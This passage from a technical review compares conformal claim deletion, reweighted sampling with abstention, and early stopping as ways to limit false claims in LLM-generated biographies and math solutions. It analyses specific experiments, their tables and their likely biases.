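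In this example, a model that makes false statements only 5% of the time must have a miscalibration of at least about 15%. A model can reach a low error rate only by departing from the statistics of its training text, which reweighting does deliberately. If 20% of the answers are false and a perfect scorer removes them, 20% of the probability moves to the remaining answers, which is about as much change as the bound requires.

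Reweighting a model's distribution does not supply facts the model lacks. A model that has never seen someone's birthday and guesses a date at random is right about once in 365 attempts. With β = 0.1 and a perfect scorer, reweighted sampling would abstain about 98% of the time. If it could not abstain, it would return the correct date after an average of 365 draws, but only because the scorer already contained that information.

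## What happened when the two were tested side by side

Only Emmenegger and colleagues seem to have compared claim deletion and reweighted sampling on the same prompts. They used 682 biography subjects from FActScore and 500 problems from MATH. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 20 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them. They fixed β at 0.1 and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset, each with 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration.

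Deletion took a single answer and removed the sentences that scored below its cutoff. Reweighting chose from the 20 answers and the abstention. GPT-5.4 then judged one output per prompt from each method. A solution counted as complete if its final answer matched the reference. For each biography, the judge gave three ratings from 1 to 5 for how strongly it agreed that the text covers the most important facts, that it reads as coherent prose, and that it would satisfy someone who had asked for a short biography. Abstentions went to the judge as a stock sentence saying "I don't know who or what" the subject is.

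Most of the results are curves with few exact numbers, but their directions are clear.

| Measure | Biographies | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Error target | both methods met it | both methods met it |
| Usefulness, counting abstentions | deletion higher | reweighting higher at strict targets, lower at loose ones |
| Usefulness, leaving out abstentions | reweighting higher at strict targets | reweighting higher at strict targets |
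| Claims per output, leaving out abstentions | substantially more with reweighting | substantially more with reweighting |
| Share of all claims that are true | similar | similar |

The unfiltered answers already met targets below about 40% for biographies and 50% for mathematics, so deletion left the answers unchanged. Reweighting still abstained about 10% of the time at these targets because of β.

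### Mathematics

Deletion began to leave very many solutions incomplete at targets of about 60%, not far above the point where filtering starts. Reweighting lost less, and the share of its returned solutions that were complete rose as the target became stricter.

Some of that rise must come from hard problems dropping out, since reweighting abstains on them more often. But when the researchers counted every abstention as incomplete, so that both methods were scored on the same problems, reweighting still did better at strict targets. This is the experiment's best evidence for reweighting.

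The random amount that the researchers add to each score may explain why deletion failed so early, though they did not test this. It turns a perfect score of 1 into a random value between 0.99 and 1. If GPT-4o gives some false steps a perfect score, deletion can remove them only with a cutoff above 0.99, and which of the perfect-scoring steps survive is then random. At a cutoff of 0.995, half of these steps disappear, whether or not they are true. A solution with ten such steps then loses its last line half the time and keeps all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. Reweighting uses the same noisy scores, but the noise only affects which whole solution the reader gets.

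Two features of the test made things easier for deletion. The first is that completeness was judged only by the final answer, so a solution with missing steps in the middle could still count as complete. Nobody rated whether the remaining steps formed an argument.

Deletion's other advantage was the labelling. GPT-5.4 labelled each step as if the earlier steps were right, so deletion could keep results calculated from a wrong number, as with answer B in the pens example. Stricter labels would have required a higher cutoff, which would have removed more text. Deletion did worse on mathematics despite both advantages.

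### Biographies

As the target became stricter, the biographies from both methods got worse, and those produced by deletion got worse faster. The gap was mainly in completeness and helpfulness. Even at high targets, GPT-5.4 still rated the texts from both methods as fluent when they weren't abstentions.

This weakens the argument that deletion ruins prose, which is one of the reasons Emmenegger and colleagues give for their method. In this test, deletion left biographies short on detail more than it made them incoherent. However, the prompt had asked for one fact per sentence, and almost any sentence can be removed from such a text without leaving a visible gap. Ordinary prose would probably suffer more, because words like "however" and "as a result" make its sentences depend on each other. A fluency rating also misses some of the damage, such as a pronoun that now refers to the wrong person.

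Deletion scored higher when abstentions were counted. The judge rated a heavily cut biography above an admission of ignorance. None of the three statements were about whether the biography was true, so an abstention got no credit for avoiding an error. The researchers acknowledge that real users may value a refusal differently.

The choice of β also lowered reweighting's average. If a typical biography earns 4 points and an abstention earns 1, abstaining 10% of the time on famous people lowers the average score for that group by 0.3 points with no benefit. With a smaller β, deletion's lead on this measure might shrink or disappear.

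### The same number of claims, spread differently

At intermediate targets, the two methods returned about the same number of claims per prompt, and about the same share of those claims were true. Deletion cut claims fairly evenly across prompts, while reweighting made its cuts mostly on hard prompts and left the easier ones with full-length answers.

Suppose ten prompts each produce an answer with ten claims. Deletion might leave five claims in every answer, while reweighting might return five full answers and five abstentions, so both return 50 claims. Half a biography may be about half as useful to the reader as a whole one, or more if the best-known facts survive, but half a calculation is usually of very little use. This difference accounts for much of the contrast between the two datasets. It also fits the view of Mo and colleagues that judging claims separately is good enough for recalling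 facts but fails for reasoning.

Reweighting did worse than deletion on one measure, since slightly fewer of its biographies were entirely true when abstentions were excluded. Emmenegger and colleagues attribute this to people the model knows little about, for whom reweighting can reduce errors only by abstaining. When two methods have the same overall error rate, the one that abstains more has a higher error rate among the answers it gives. For example, suppose both methods return a false claim in 20% of all outputs, including abstentions. If deletion abstains on 5% of prompts and reweighting on 20%, then about 21% of deletion's answers contain an error, compared with 25% of reweighting's.

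### What could have tilted the comparison

Leaving out abstentions means comparing the two methods on biographies of different people. Reweighting abstains mostly on obscure subjects, so its remaining biographies are about people who are easier to write about.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Half the subjects are famous and half are obscure. Under either method, a biography of a famous person earns 4.5 points and a biography of an obscure one earns 3. Deletion returns a text for everyone and averages 3.75. Reweighting returns one for 90% of the famous subjects and 30% of the obscure ones. Its texts average 4.1, but its overall average is 2.9 if each abstention earns 1 point. As in the experiment, reweighting scores higher than deletion only when abstentions are excluded, although here both methods produce equally good texts for the same subject.

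Some of the real gap must come from the texts themselves, because deletion shortens them. One could measure how much by comparing only the prompts on which both methods returned something. Emmenegger and colleagues do not separately report how often each method abstained, which would also help.

The number of draws probably matters more than anything else in the design. Reweighting could choose from 20 answers, while deletion started with one. In the pens example, reweighting with a single draw returned the full solution slightly less often than deletion did. The experiment did not test reweighting with one draw or deletion from the best of 20, either of which would have shown how much of the benefit came from extra attempts and how much from keeping answers whole.

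The version of deletion tested also left out Mohri and Hashimoto's merging step. This probably made little difference. Merging might have raised deletion's fluency rating, but that was already high, and merging cannot restore missing facts.

The comparison put deletion at a disadvantage on mathematics by leaving out dependency-graph deletion, which should produce more coherent texts there than ordinary deletion. But including it might not have closed the gap in completeness, because when Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested it, its error-free outputs contained the correct final answer no more often than those of ordinary deletion.

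Both methods used GPT-4o's stated confidence instead of the frequency scores that Mohri and Hashimoto had found most promising. The researchers already had 20 answers per prompt, so they could have computed frequency scores without generating anything new. Better scores might have helped either method, and it is hard to guess which would have gained more.

Short answers favoured reweighting. The prompt asked for concise biographies and told the model to omit anything it was unsure of, so more answers passed in full. Reweighting would probably have abstained much more often if the answers had contained about 25 claims each, as they did in other studies.

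GPT-5.4's ratings of biographies are weaker evidence than its ratings of mathematics. It had a reference solution for mathematics, but for biographies it had only the subject's name and the text, so it had to rely on memory to decide whether the text included the most important facts about an obscure person. Language models used as judges also tend to rate longer texts higher, which would favor reweighting whenever it returned a longer text. The researchers call for human ratings as a next step.

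The test also used fewer distinct prompts than ten splits of 50 might suggest. Random splits overlap, so only about 360 of the biography subjects and 330 of the problems would be expected to appear in at least one test set. The splits also share most of their calibration data, so the confidence intervals, which measure variation between splits, probably understate the uncertainty. Neither problem favours either method, but both are reasons not to read much into small differences in the ratings.

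### Stopping at the first risky step

A search in October 2026 found no replication or critique of this experiment. The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists *Conformal Steering of LLMs via Posterior Sampling*, which has a nearly identical abstract and appears to be another version of the same work.

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a second comparison. It tests dependency-graph deletion against a system that stops writing when the solution becomes too risky. Like reweighting, stopping acts before the answer is finished and leaves no gaps in the middle of the text, but it is not reweighted sampling because the system does not choose between whole answers.

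The system builds a solution claim by claim, along with its dependency graph. After each claim, it computes

risk score = estimated risk of an error so far + λ × number of claims

The first part of the score comes from a small trained network, and the second is a fixed penalty, λ, for each claim. If λ is large enough, the score can never fall as the solution grows, so a solution that has crossed the cutoff cannot become acceptable again. This serves the same purpose as the upper envelope in reweighting.

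The researchers set the cutoff using the calibration solutions that contain an error. They record each solution's risk score at the point where its first false claim appears, then choose a cutoff that only a share α of those scores fall below. At a 90% target, about 91% of the outputs on MATH and 92% on GSM8K were free of false claims. But the outputs kept on average only 35% of the claims on MATH and 27% on GSM8K, so most of them cannot have been full solutions.

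The researchers therefore also let the models reason further and give a final answer, with an 80% target. They report the share of wrong answers each method fixed and the share of right answers it spoiled. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 500 for Llama on GSM8K and out of 50 for every other row, so readers can work out the accuracy before and after each method was applied.

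| Model and problems | Original answers | With graph deletion | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 51% | 21% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, GSM8K | 66% | 20% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 52% | 16% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 18% | 14% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, MATH | 76% | 40% | 78% |

Early stopping beat deletion in all six cases, but it did not always beat the original answers. On GSM8K, early stopping lowered the small DeepSeek model's accuracy by ten percentage points because it made 15 right answers wrong and corrected only 10 wrong ones.

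The paper's headline improvement of 18.77% is the share of wrong answers fixed minus the share of right answers spoiled by early stopping, averaged over the six cases. This is different from the gap to deletion, which is about 65 percentage points on the same measure.

The gap is suspiciously large. Deletion spoiled between 39% and 77% of the right answers here, whereas Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that completing a solution from coherently filtered steps reduced errors. The two studies used different models and procedures, but the deletion baseline here looks unusually weak. It is also unclear what counts as "right", because the reference answers came from what Wang and colleagues call "randomized rethinking" and may be a model's own answers. Qwen3-4B originally matched them on only 18% of the MATH problems, which is surprisingly low for a model trained to reason. The results suggest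 that intervening while the model writes can help with calculations, but they are not a reliable measure of how much.

Early stopping and deletion used similar numbers of tokens, which strengthens this comparison. With Llama on GSM8K, early stopping used about 1,920 per problem and deletion about 2,090. Deletion's advantage therefore cannot come from drawing many more answers, though reweighting's might.

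Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite guarantee, under which 90% of the outputs must keep every true claim. The answers then contained about half a false claim on average. On 59 GSM8K problems where an error came within the first few steps, this guarantee spoiled fewer right answers than the guarantee against false claims (21% compared with 28%) but fixed slightly fewer wrong ones. A small error rate in the steps may be acceptable if the model will go on to check and finish the solution.

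### Choosing an answer and then deleting from it

Several systems combine sampling with filtering, but they usually filter whole answers. *SAFER* first samples candidate answers, abstaining if sampling is unlikely to produce an acceptable one, and then filters them. Quach and colleagues filter individual sentences, which is closer to deleting claims, but their method returns a collection of sentences from different answers rather than one edited answer.

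*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion and reweighting for different tasks. For medical questions, it deletes claims and controls the average share of false claims among those that remain. For tasks such as designing biological molecules, it reweights the outputs of a new model. Deletion makes little sense for these tasks because removing the doubtful parts of a sequence produces a different sequence, which is not necessarily safer.

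This version of reweighting also has a different fallback. It starts from an older model known to be safe and limits how many times likelier the new model can make any output than the older model does. That limit is calibrated on the older model's outputs. The system behaves almost like the older model when the limit is strict and almost like the new model when it is loose. A question-answering system could use the same idea to fall back on a cautious model's short answer instead of "I don't know".

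The most obvious way to combine the two methods is to draw several answers, choose the best one and delete its remaining doubtful claims. No one seems to have compared this with either method alone.

| Method | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Deletion from one answer | 22.5 true claims on average |
| Reweighting with β = 0.1 | all 25 true claims 39% of the time, otherwise an abstention |
| Choosing the answer with the fewest false claims out of 20, then deleting them | all 25 true claims 77% of the time, otherwise nearly always 24 |

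The guarantee for deletion would still hold if every calibration prompt went through the same selection before anyone checked the claims. The ranking argument would then apply to the selected answers, and checkers would need to read only one answer per prompt, compared with 20 for reweighting.

A real scorer would do worse than the table suggests. Selection favours answers whose errors the scorer has missed. Those errors would push up the deletion cutoff, which would then remove more of the true claims that selection had gained. Choosing the answer by the product of its claim scores would also work poorly, because one bad claim can rule out a good answer even though deletion would remove that claim anyway. A better rule would be to choose the answer with the most claims above a provisional cutoff set on separate data.
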